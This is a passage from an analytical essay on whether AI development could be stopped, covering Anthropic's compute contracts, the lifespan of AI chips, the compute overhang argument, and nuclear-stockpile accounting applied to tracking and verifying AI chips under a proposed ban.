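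Adding Anthropic's commitments to those of its suppliers also risks double counting. For example, Amazon may lease a building, fill it with chips and sell the computing to Anthropic. Amazon's rent and Anthropic's minimum spend then both pay for the same capacity.

### What the contracts do not require

Anthropic's contracts oblige it to pay for computing, but it can use that computing for things other than developing more powerful AI. Tom's Hardware estimates that of the $8.95bn Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, 27% went on serving paying customers, at most 7% on free access to Claude, and at least 66% on training, research and internal use. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so in principle it could stop training and give most of that capacity to customers.

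Customers would probably have used much of it in 2026. Anthropic says demand exceeds its capacity, and the technology analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had recently slowed or blocked their work. Some of those limits came from the plans customers had chosen, not from a shortage of chips, so the survey somewhat overstates unmet demand.

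The contracts may encourage training most strongly when business is bad. In a slump, Anthropic would have few customers waiting and idle chips it had to pay for anyway, so an extra training run would cost it little beyond salaries. A company in that position might well train more, in the hope that a better model would bring customers back.

Anthropic could also try to resell capacity. SpaceX has done something similar by renting all of its Colossus 1 data centre, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic while developing its own Grok models elsewhere. TPUs may be harder to resell. An analyst at the credit-rating agency KBRA noted that they suit a narrower group of users than Nvidia's chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Resale would also work much less well if every developer tried it in the same month, because there would be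 few buyers and prices would collapse.

A better argument for irreversibility is based on competition. Anthropic says it must expand its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. Its customers can leave at short notice, and may do so if a rival has a better model, so Anthropic has to keep training models to keep paying. The contracts therefore turn a commercial setback into a threat to the company's survival. This argument is strong for a company acting alone, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown that rivals do not join.

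Contracts that oblige AI companies to keep paying are a much weaker obstacle when a government stops all the developers at once, because customers would then have no newer model to switch to. A ban on large training runs would also leave the companies free to use their chips to serve customers, so they could keep earning money to pay the rent.

It is uncertain whether they would earn enough to pay. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts with stated amounts will cost an average of $103bn a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81bn a year at the end of October. However, about $37bn of the annual cost is for SpaceX, whose contract Anthropic could cancel. The other four contracts would then average about $66bn a year, which the October revenue would cover, with little left for smaller suppliers, staff and everything else.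 The investor Michael Burry is much more pessimistic. According to Asianet Newsable's *How Will Anthropic Fund Its Massive $900B Spending Commitment*, he calculates that revenue must grow by at least 11.6% a month through 2027. Starting from $81bn, that growth would bring annual revenue to about $375bn by the end of 2027, far more than these five contracts require.

Anthropic also has a large reserve. It held $131.9bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its November share sale added about $105bn before fees, including a private placement described in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). With no revenue, the reserve would cover the contracted payments until about early 2029, assuming that they are spread evenly after the first year and ignoring all other costs. So Anthropic could afford to halt training for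 a year, but if it closed the business and honoured every contract, the payments would eventually exhaust the reserve.

Ordinary shareholders also could not easily force the company to carry on, because the founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit of developing advanced AI responsibly. These arrangements allow the people in charge to accept losses but do not guarantee that they will.

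### When a contract gives way

Companies often revise contracts before they expire. Anthropic's reported revisions in 2026 mostly increased what it had to pay. Its monthly bill from SpaceX is due to reach about $3.1bn, up from the $1.25bn first agreed in May. The minimum it must spend with Microsoft rose from $31.4bn in the draft prospectus to at least $47.2bn in November.

Most of Lambda's contract became cancellable for a different reason. The company failed to secure the lease on a facility by the agreed deadline, which gave both sides the right to cancel $34.9bn of the $41.3bn total. That right is of little use to a company that is short of computing. Neither side had given notice by mid-November, and Anthropic said that it did not currently intend to, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*.

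Other suppliers may also fail to deliver. According to Patience, Nscale has not yet raised the money its contract depends on. The unsecured bonds of CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI computing, yield around 15%, which suggests investors see a substantial risk of default. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* quotes Anthropic's warning that capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its suppliers lose their funding. Lenders who fear default could therefore slow the build-up even if every AI company wanted to continue.

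If Anthropic ran short of money, it could pay part of its rent by issuing Broadcom up to $42bn of notes that carry 9% interest and convert into shares. If Anthropic missed certain revenue conditions, the rate would rise to 13%, and the notes could convert at 85% of the market price. Existing shareholders would bear much of the cost, but Anthropic would keep its chips and avoid an immediate default.

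Default would free the company from contracts it can't otherwise cancel, because American bankruptcy law lets a reorganising company reject leases and supply contracts. Suppliers are left with claims for damages that the company may never pay in full. Others would then bear the losses. In October, a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a $63bn purchase of Broadcom equipment for lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom must cover the difference. If $40bn were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15bn, Broadcom would pay $14bn and the lenders would lose $11bn. Broadcom's total exposure could reach about $43bn.

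A buyer who paid $15bn for equipment that had cost far more could run it profitably at prices that would have ruined Anthropic. So bankruptcy can end one company's programme while making computing cheaper for the next company. Bankruptcy would probably still slow new construction, because lenders who had just lost $11bn would ask for better terms or refuse to lend.

A government might step in to prevent those losses. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, has noted that guarantees from suppliers can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. The more widely the losses would spread, the more reluctant a government may be to restrict AI in ways that reduce the companies' revenue, which would make stopping politically as well as financially difficult.

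A rescue would also give the government unusual power over the company. Taking over Anthropic's contracted payments for the year to September 2027 would cost about $71bn, and in return ministers could demand a halt to training, or control over who buys the chips. They would have to set those conditions before they paid. If they guaranteed the contracts without conditions, taxpayers would lose money whenever AI revenue fell short, and the government would have a financial reason to keep the industry growing.

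## Computing equipment that outlasts the decision to buy it

Bankruptcy can release an AI company from its contracts, but the chips it was renting still work. The amount of computing that would remain if everybody stopped buying chips therefore has to be estimated separately from what companies owe. Energy planners have a method for questions like this, and it has produced the clearest attempts so far to calculate a date of lock-in from an inventory of equipment.

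### Emissions from plants already built

A coal-fired power station with a capacity of one gigawatt, running at 53% of full output and emitting 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, produces about 4.2 million tonnes a year. If it is ten years old and closes at the usual age of 40, it will emit another 125 million tonnes. Climate researchers call these committed emissions. They add them up for all existing equipment and compare the total with the carbon budget, the amount people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit.

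Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010) estimated in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* that the world's existing energy equipment would emit 496 gigatonnes of CO2 between 2010 and 2060, with lower and upper scenarios of 282 and 701. The estimated warming was about 1.3 °C, below the 2 °C limit that governments had agreed on, so most of the danger in 2010 lay in equipment that nobody had built yet.

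A year later, the International Energy Agency (IEA) used the method to set a deadline. According to its *The world is locking itself into an unsustainable energy future* (2011), existing power stations, buildings and factories already accounted for four-fifths of the energy emissions permitted up to 2035 on a path to 2 °C of warming. Without further action by 2017, the equipment in place by then would account for all the permitted emissions. National Geographic (2011) explained that everything built afterwards would have to be emissions-free. The Irish Times' *There is still time* reported a stronger warning that "the door will be closed forever" unless an international agreement took effect by 2017.

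Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) repeated the count for the end of 2018 in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*. Existing equipment would emit 658 gigatonnes, and proposed power plants would add 188, for a total of 846. The remaining budget for 1.5 °C was 420–580 gigatonnes, so the world had already built too much to meet that target without closing plants early, capturing their emissions or removing carbon dioxide from the air. But the budget for 2 °C, the limit that the IEA's deadline concerned, was 1,170–1,500 gigatonnes, so there was still room under that limit a year after the deadline.

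The two calculations used different budgets. The IEA counted only what the world could emit by 2035 on one particular path, whereas Tong and colleagues compared their total with everything the world could still emit. A world that emits too much before 2035 can in principle make up for it with faster cuts later, though at a much higher cost. The IEA had estimated that every dollar of cleaner investment avoided in the power sector before 2020 would require an extra $4.30 afterwards.

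The totals also depend heavily on how long plants run. Tong and colleagues assumed 40 years for power plants and industrial boilers, in line with past experience. Existing equipment would emit 226 gigatonnes if lifetimes and rates of use were both very low, and 1,479 if both were very high. Changing the lifetime alone by five years shifts the total by 70–100 gigatonnes. The central estimate exceeded the top of the 1.5 °C budget by only 78 gigatonnes, so whether emissions exceed that limit depends on whether plants last 35 years or 40.

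Committed emissions are a forecast of what equipment will emit if nobody pays or compels its owners to change their plans. Owners and governments can choose an earlier closing date. If the power station in the example closed at 25 years old, its committed emissions would fall by half. Germany's Moorburg coal station opened in 2015 and stopped selling electricity at the end of 2020, after its owner won compensation in a government auction for closures. Tong and colleagues found that power and industrial plants accounted for 79% of committed emissions but less than a quarter of the equipment's value, or roughly $10 of equipment per tonne of emissions. Closing them early could be a fairly cheap way to cut emissions, provided that clean replacements are affordable.

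### The world's stock of AI chips

The equivalent for AI is committed compute, the computing capacity that will exist if all equipment already installed or ordered is delivered and runs for its normal life. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, measures the stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

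Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because chips take months to install, perhaps only 12 to 16 million of them were running. The stock had tripled in a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI does not consider the signs of a further slowdown statistically significant.

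Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. At that rate, the 20 million would become about 52 million by the end of 2026. This is a simple extrapolation, and the underlying sales estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

The stock of computing equipment would keep growing for a time after a ban on new orders, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of the largest data centre operating now. If other buyers order 12 to 18 months ahead, as Anthropic does, the stock could more than double before shrinking.

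### How long a chip lasts

Estimates of a chip's life range from about one year to more than eight, partly because people define it differently. Some mean the time until the chip breaks. Compute Law Blog reports 148 chip failures and 72 memory failures during the 54 days in which Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which works out at about 9% of the chips a year. The blog also claims that chips under heavy training often last only one or two years. But if 9% fail each year, 62% will still work after five years, and the average chip will last more than ten. Chips may fail faster as they age, so ten years is probably too optimistic, but Meta's figures do not support a two-year life.

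Amazon and Google report long service lives for their AI chips. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server containing A100s, chips that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Google has said that some of its eight-year-old TPUs are still in full use. But both companies benefit if investors believe that chips last, and a server can stay in service for years while technicians replace its parts.

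Companies spread the purchase price of chips over the years they expect to use them, an expense called depreciation. Chips that cost $30bn reduce annual profit by $5bn if the company assumes they last six years, and by $10bn if it assumes three. Before ChatGPT, cloud companies typically assumed that chips and servers would last about six years, according to the South China Morning Post (2025). The investor Michael Burry thinks two or three years is realistic. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176bn between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia defends an estimate of four to six years, according to SpaceDaily.

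The accounting dispute matters to shareholders, but it doesn't determine when anyone switches a chip off, because the purchase price is a sunk cost. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that an old chip is worth running while it covers its running costs, unless electricity is scarce. Suppose electricity is scarce, and an old chip earns $1 per kilowatt-hour where a new one would earn $4. Keeping the old chip then costs its owner $3 in lost revenue per kilowatt-hour, which may be reason enough to scrap a machine that still works.

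Rental prices are a useful test of whether older chips keep their value. Epoch AI reported that hourly chip rental prices had risen by about 30% during the first months of 2026. That suggests older chips kept their value during a shortage, but it is weak evidence of what would happen in a slump.

Chips can also move to less demanding work. Epoch AI found that, across five recent designs, developers last used a chip to train a frontier model a median of 3.9 years after its release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. They can still use it to serve customers for years afterwards. Epoch AI considers a total working life of three to six years likely.

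Five years is therefore a reasonable assumption for the average working life of a chip while factories keep producing better ones. If production stopped, owners would probably use their chips for longer, because they would have no better chips to run on the same electricity.

### If production stopped

The table below is calculated from assumed rates. In the first column of results, chips last five years on average and retire at random, so the stock shrinks by about 18% a year. In the second, every chip lasts exactly five years, and the stock had been tripling annually before production stopped. The third combines random retirement with algorithmic progress that triples what each remaining chip can do every year, a rate assumed for illustration.

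| Years after production stops | Chips left, random retirement | Chips left, exactly five years each | What the randomly retiring chips can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 99% | 2.5 times the start |
| 2 | 67% | 97% | 6 times |
| 3 | 55% | 89% | 15 times |
| 4 | 45% | 67% | 36 times |
| 5 | 37% | None | 89 times |

Even as the stock of chips shrinks, what it can do grows about 2.5-fold a year because methods improve. Methods would need to improve by only 22% a year to make up for the lost chips. They might well improve more slowly if researchers had less computing for experiments, but progress would have to slow a great deal before what the stock can do began to fall.

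The third column shows why the age of equipment matters. When a stock triples every year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old, so if purchases stop, most of it keeps running until near the end of its fixed lifetime. Likewise, the average coal plant in 2018 was 11 years old in China and almost 40 in the United States, so a halt to construction would have reduced coal capacity much sooner in the United States than in China.

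The method fails at its last step, the comparison with a budget. Under random retirement, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would supply about 100 million chip-years of computing. Nobody knows whether that is too much, because nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a dangerous system. Unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, which causes about as much warming as it did in 2011, the same chip can do more every year, so the amount of computing needed would also fall as training methods improved.

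### The compute overhang argument

Some opponents of a pause in training argue that AI development would be more dangerous after the pause ended. Hardware would accumulate during the pause, creating a compute overhang, a stock of hardware much larger than existing training runs use. Developers could then use it all at once, so capabilities would jump instead of rising through intermediate systems that people could study. In 2023, OpenAI gave a smaller overhang as one reason to prefer that advanced AI arrive sooner.

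The size of the jump depends on what continues during the pause. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, the effective computing used in the largest training run grows 15-fold a year. Suppose governments ban larger runs for two years but allow chip sales, and the total computing power of the world's chips grows 2.6-fold a year. When the ban ends, a developer using the same share of those chips as before could train with 6.8 times as much computing and methods nine times as efficient. Its first new model would use 61 times as much effective computing as its last, an increase about four times the usual annual one.

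Without the pause, however, the increase over those two years would have been 225-fold, so in this example AI is still less advanced after the jump than it would otherwise have been, and people have had two more years to prepare. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how they learn. The delay would be more useful if they could spend it developing better ways of testing and controlling AI, but much of it may be wasted if they learn mainly by studying each new generation of systems, as Gans argues about harms in general.

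Stopping chip production as well would remove most of the overhang. If chips are retired at random, 67% would remain after two years, and the ninefold improvement in methods would produce a sixfold increase rather than a 61-fold one. A ban on training alone might slow chip purchases, since developers would have less use for new chips. But it probably wouldn't stop them, because customers would still want to use existing models and much of the world's AI computing goes to work other than training.

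Developers might also be unable to use all the accumulated hardware right away. A large training run depends on many smaller experiments, and Epoch AI has estimated that research and experiments took up most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024. A developer that had trained nothing larger for two years would still need to do some of this work. That would probably spread the jump over months, but if the pause allowed small experiments, developers could do much of the work in advance.

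Governments could spread the jump over years by raising the permitted size of training runs in stages, much like the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose. But the limit would become harder to enforce as training methods improve. If their efficiency triples every year, a training run that would fill today's largest data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, would need only about 170,000 in two years, so many more owners of computing equipment could break the limit.

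The overhang argument is therefore strong against a pause that lets chip production continue and then ends abruptly, but much weaker against one that also covers chip production and ends in stages, provided that governments can enforce it. The argument also fits poorly with OpenAI's Stargate project, since a company worried about accumulated hardware has a reason to buy less of it.

### Switching off the hardware

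Turning off a data centre is technically easy, but the AI company using it may not control it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and if either stopped work, its suppliers could rent the chips to someone else. The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That was between 38% and 51% of the chips then running, so even if all five had stopped, others would still have been using about half the world's AI computing.

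A government is better placed to reach AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the stock of AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and 72% of the AI computing sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The American government could therefore reach most of the world's AI chips through a handful of companies, although it would struggle with any it could not locate.

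Switching off chips does not remove the models already trained on them. A trained model remains on disk, and its owner can run it elsewhere on far fewer chips than it took to train. Developers could also still train new models after deep cuts in the number of chips. If a government destroyed 95% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 1 million would remain. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with that many could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

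## Stockpiles that become too large to account for

Governments would have to find 95% of the world's AI chips before they could destroy them or switch them off. Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem soon after 1945. A state that had produced a large amount of plutonium or enriched uranium could not prove to its rivals exactly how much it had made. Even if it handed over every weapon it declared, its rivals could not rule out that it had kept others.

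### How a small error can hide an arsenal

Accountants at a nuclear plant track nuclear material much as they would track goods in a warehouse. They start with the opening stock, add everything the plant produced or received, and subtract everything it shipped, used up or threw away. Then they compare the result with a measurement of what is actually there. The two figures rarely agree, because plutonium sticks to the insides of pipes and ends up in waste that is hard to measure, and because operators can only estimate how much a reactor has made. Accountants call the gap an inventory difference.

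Inspectors can't tell from the gap alone whether it is an error or a theft, so a state could hide as much material as a plausible error would explain:

weapons that could be hidden = error rate × stock / material per weapon

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one weapon. If errors of 1% in plutonium accounting are plausible, a state that has made 1 tonne could hide 10 kg, enough for about one weapon. With the same percentage error, a state that has made 100 tonnes could hide 1 tonne, enough for 125 weapons.

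Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. If accountants weigh 100 equal batches and each weighing is off by about 1% in a random direction, most of the errors cancel and the total is typically off by 0.1%. But a scale that reads 1% high every time makes the total 1% too high, and weighing everything again on the same scale won't reveal the mistake.

In *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012), the Department of Energy reported that the country had produced or acquired 111.7 tonnes of plutonium and had an inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes. That is 2.1% of the total, or enough for 300 weapons at 8 kg each. The department has stated that 4 kg can be enough for a weapon, which would double the number. The report's 1996 edition had put the difference at 2.8 tonnes, so the revision changed it by enough plutonium for 50 weapons at 8 kg each.

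The department attributes the gap to causes such as imprecise measurement, spills and rounding, and there is no sign that anyone stole the plutonium. But a Russian inspector would have to take much of that explanation on trust.

Hidden weapons matter more when each side is allowed to keep fewer. Three hundred hidden weapons would change little between two countries that openly hold 5,000 each. If both have promised to hold none, a country that cheats could be the only one with nuclear weapons.

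### What negotiators understood by 1955

In 1946 the United States had only nine nuclear weapons, so past production was not yet the main worry. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, written for the State Department that year, dealt mostly with future production. It concluded that inspectors could not reliably stop states from diverting material from their own plants, and proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and dangerous plants.

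The United Nations set up a commission in January 1946 to plan the elimination of atomic weapons. A history published by the IAEA attributes the commission's failure to distrust between the Americans and the Soviets. In 1951 the Soviet Union rejected a Western plan to disclose and verify all armaments in stages, according to an official American chronology in the online archive of ICAAD, a human-rights organisation.

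By 1955 the American arsenal had grown to about 2,400 weapons. That February, President Eisenhower told his advisers he would accept the abolition of nuclear weapons at once if someone could show him a foolproof system for it, but he had become convinced that nobody could, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, replied that taking no steps also carried grave risks.

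American delegates gave a more specific reason at the United Nations in March. According to the ICAAD chronology, they cited difficulties in "accounting fully for all past production of nuclear materials", which raised doubt that any foreseeable plan could guarantee the elimination of all nuclear weapons.

In the passage quoted in the ICAAD chronology, the Soviet proposals of 10 May 1955 warn that states could evade international control by "organizing clandestine manufacture" of weapons, which is a problem of future production. Some accounts treat the proposals as another admission that inspectors could no longer reconstruct past output. The Soviet government did recognise the danger of growing stockpiles, but it did not make that admission in this passage.

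The evidence on the American review is also more limited than the usual account implies. Harold Stassen, whom Eisenhower had appointed in March to re-examine disarmament policy, recommended on 26 May that the United States stop proposing the elimination of nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that recommendation without giving past production as the reason. Stassen wanted to concentrate on preventing surprise attack, partly by controlling aircraft and missiles. As in the example of 5,000 weapons on each side, he also reasoned that the United States need not worry much if the Soviets smuggled "a few bombs" to China, because it would keep its own large arsenal for the first five or ten years.

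In December 1955, the Australian delegate, Sir Percy Spender, argued that any effective control body would have to keep a rigorous account of stockpiles, but that nobody had devised an inspection method that could discover how much nuclear material a country had already made (United Nations, *First Committee, 806th Meeting*, 1955). At the same meeting, Britain's Anthony Nutting complained that the Soviet plan put inspectors at railway stations but not in barracks or arms factories, where they could check whether a country was disarming.

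The Americans had openly acknowledged the accounting problem by March 1955, and others did so later that year. The Americans also gave up on abolition because Stassen's group had come to believe that substantial disarmament was not in America's interest. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1955), Stassen told Dulles that going below the present level would be dangerous because the Soviet Union could reverse course faster. The difficulty of verification was real, but it also suited officials who wanted to keep the weapons.

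Governments then looked for measures that did not require a full account of past production. An American memorandum from the Eisenhower Library (1956) proposed that nuclear powers transfer previously produced material, in stages, to supervised peaceful use. Each side could verify what it received without knowing how much the other still held. Another idea was to stop producing material for weapons, which inspectors could check by watching the plants. But a halt would leave existing stocks in place, and the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1957) records Stassen's report that the Russians worried the United States could go on turning its stock into new weapons.

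Neither side had to accept such a halt, and neither did. The National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are* argues that both sides used the proposal partly as propaganda and put their military positions before diplomacy. Better measurement would not have removed that obstacle.

### A small stock that inspectors could check

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had completed six and was working on a seventh. It took them apart, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and disclosed the programme in March 1993.

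IAEA inspectors had to reconstruct how much highly enriched uranium South Africa's plant had made since the 1970s. They compared years of operating records with the uranium fed into the plant, the enriched product and the waste. The figures did not agree at first. After further work, the inspectors concluded that South Africa's declaration was consistent with what the plant could have produced.

Each South African bomb used about 55 kg of highly enriched uranium, so seven would have needed about 385 kg. A 5% error in accounting for that uranium would be 19 kg, enough for about a third of a bomb. The same percentage error in the American plutonium stock would be 5.6 tonnes, enough for roughly 700 weapons.

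South Africa's small stock made the inspectors' work easier, and so did its government's cooperation. The government wanted the inspectors to believe its account, gave them operating records and let them visit undeclared sites. A larger programme run by a less willing government would have been much harder to check, even with the same measuring equipment.

### Breakout time in Iran

Inspectors may know accurately how much nuclear material a state holds and still have little time to act if it decides to build a weapon. Breakout time is how long the state would need to turn that material into enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon. It excludes the time needed to build the weapon itself, which could be many more months.

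For uranium, the calculation is a division:

breakout time = enrichment work still needed / enrichment work the centrifuges can do per year

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. Engineers measure the work in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, and f, p and w are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, then

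SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

where

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The table applies this to 27.8 kg of 90% enriched uranium, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235, the IAEA's threshold for one weapon. It assumes the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. The last column uses the 5,060 first-generation centrifuges that Iran could run under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and assumes each provides 0.9 SWU a year.

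| Starting enrichment | Uranium needed | Work still needed | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | 14 months |
| 3.67% (reactor fuel) | 740 kg | 1,920 SWU | 5 months |
| 20% | 126 kg | 510 SWU | 6 weeks |
| 60% | 42 kg | 126 SWU | 10 days |

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because it consists of removing atoms of the unwanted isotope, which make up 993 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium. By the time the uranium is enriched to 60%, the centrifuges have removed nearly all of them.

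The governments that negotiated the 2015 agreement wanted Iran's breakout time to be at least a year, up from an estimated two or three months. The agreement capped Iran's centrifuges and let it keep only 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to no more than 3.67%, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. By the method in the table, that stock would have saved Iran about 950 SWU. The remaining 4,400 or so would have taken the permitted centrifuges just under 12 months.

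The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year. Iran started enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021 and installed faster centrifuges. In July 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks. In May 2025, the Defense Intelligence Agency judged it was probably less than one week.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA estimated that on the first day of the attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Its inspectors then lost access to the stock. In autumn 2025 the agency's director, Rafael Grossi, said most of the uranium was probably still at the bombed sites, but in November the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the material for five months.

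The bombing probably lengthened the breakout time by destroying centrifuges, but it also made estimates of that time far less certain. A hidden set of 174 advanced centrifuges, each doing about 5 SWU a year, could finish enriching enough uranium for one weapon in less than eight weeks. Whether Iran has such a set and can still reach its uranium matters more than a small error in the 440.9 kg stockpile figure. Inspectors in Iran had to find material they had already measured, whereas those in South Africa had to work out how much had existed.

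### Applying the arithmetic to AI chips

Similarly, multiplying the world stock of AI chips by the untracked share gives the number that could escape a ban on large training runs. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that training a frontier model requires 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for stopping the development of superintelligent AI.

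By the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold. Ten thousand would be 0.05% of that total, and 100,000 would be 0.5%. If the stock reaches 52 million by the end of 2026, the same quantities would be about 0.02% and 0.2%. If inspectors lost track of chips at the 2.1% rate found in the American plutonium accounts, they would be unable to account for 420,000 of the 20 million.

Smuggling alone may exceed the smaller of Barnett's two figures. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1bn of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months despite American export controls. At about $31,000 each, $1bn would buy some 32,000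 H100s, or fewer of the newer models.

Chinese officials may be able to locate these smuggled chips even though American officials cannot account for them. If China joined an agreement and wanted it to work, it might find many of them in its own companies' data centres. If it wanted to cheat, the chips would be useful because, as Barnett points out, they may leave no formal records to trace. He also worries that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

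Inspectors could start with the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing, which is still in relatively few large data centres. The rest, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, was spread across many more owners. Millions of the chips sold by then were not yet running. Nearly all of these were probably on their way to ordinary customers, but an inspector who checked only working data centres would miss far more chips than a secret training run needs.

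### A limit of 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a much lower limit than 10,000 chips. Under the agreement, no one could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would locate existing chips, track new ones as factories produced them and at first give inspectors continuing physical access to the monitored sites. The limits could change during negotiations or after the agreement took effect.

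Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. At 40% of their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about a century to do that many. A secret cluster of 10,000 would need about two months, and one of 100,000 about six days. Like breakout time, these periods limit how long inspectors would have to discover a violation. Monthly visits might catch the 10,000-chip cluster before it finished but could easily miss the 100,000-chip one.

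The limit is less useful against an owner who connects many small clusters. Reaching 10,000 chips this way would take 625 clusters of 16 and cost about $310m. Training across scattered sites is harder because the chips must exchange so much data, but researchers are making it easier. Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each option would mean checking more people who have done nothing wrong.

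A group of 16 chips could also run a large model that somebody else had trained. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about 1 terabyte, according to Barnett, and 16 H100s have a total of 1.28 terabytes of memory. The proposed limit would therefore stop one cluster from training a frontier model but not from running one.

### How a chip can report its location

Inspectors could verify roughly where an internet-connected chip is by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than about 1,000 km away by cable. The chip's owner can make it look farther away by delaying the answer, but can't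 make it look closer by speeding up the signal.

This method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device near the server. Inspectors also can't use it to find a disconnected chip. Barnett therefore recommends tamper-resistant mechanisms that are always on, so that a chip works only while it can confirm its location.

Current technology is some way short of that. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed software that could verify a chip's location, but customers would choose whether to install it, and smugglers presumably would not. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would have made location verification a condition of exporting advanced chips. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department six months to set the requirement.

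Tracking new chips would quickly cover most of the stock. If every chip sold after the end of 2025 had a reliable tracker and the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the older chips would make up only about 15% of the stock after two years. But there would still be millions of these older chips, and the number a secret developer needs doesn't depend on the size of the world's supply.

Barnett considers new chips easier to control than old ones because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips. He would keep production concentrated through export controls on chipmaking equipment, and would encourage small customers to rent computing from large data centres instead of buying chips. These measures could preserve a later government's ability to stop AI development without stopping it now. They would also give a few cloud companies more control over who can use AI, which may be a serious drawback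 if no government ever stops development.

### Where chips differ from plutonium

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. A manufacturer can give every chip a serial number and record its buyer, so its counting error need not grow in proportion to its output. The 2.1% comparison gives a sense of scale but is not a forecast. Epoch AI's sales estimates are much rougher because Epoch has to infer figures that manufacturers can look up. The serious errors occur after the sale, when owners resell chips, move them or lie about them.

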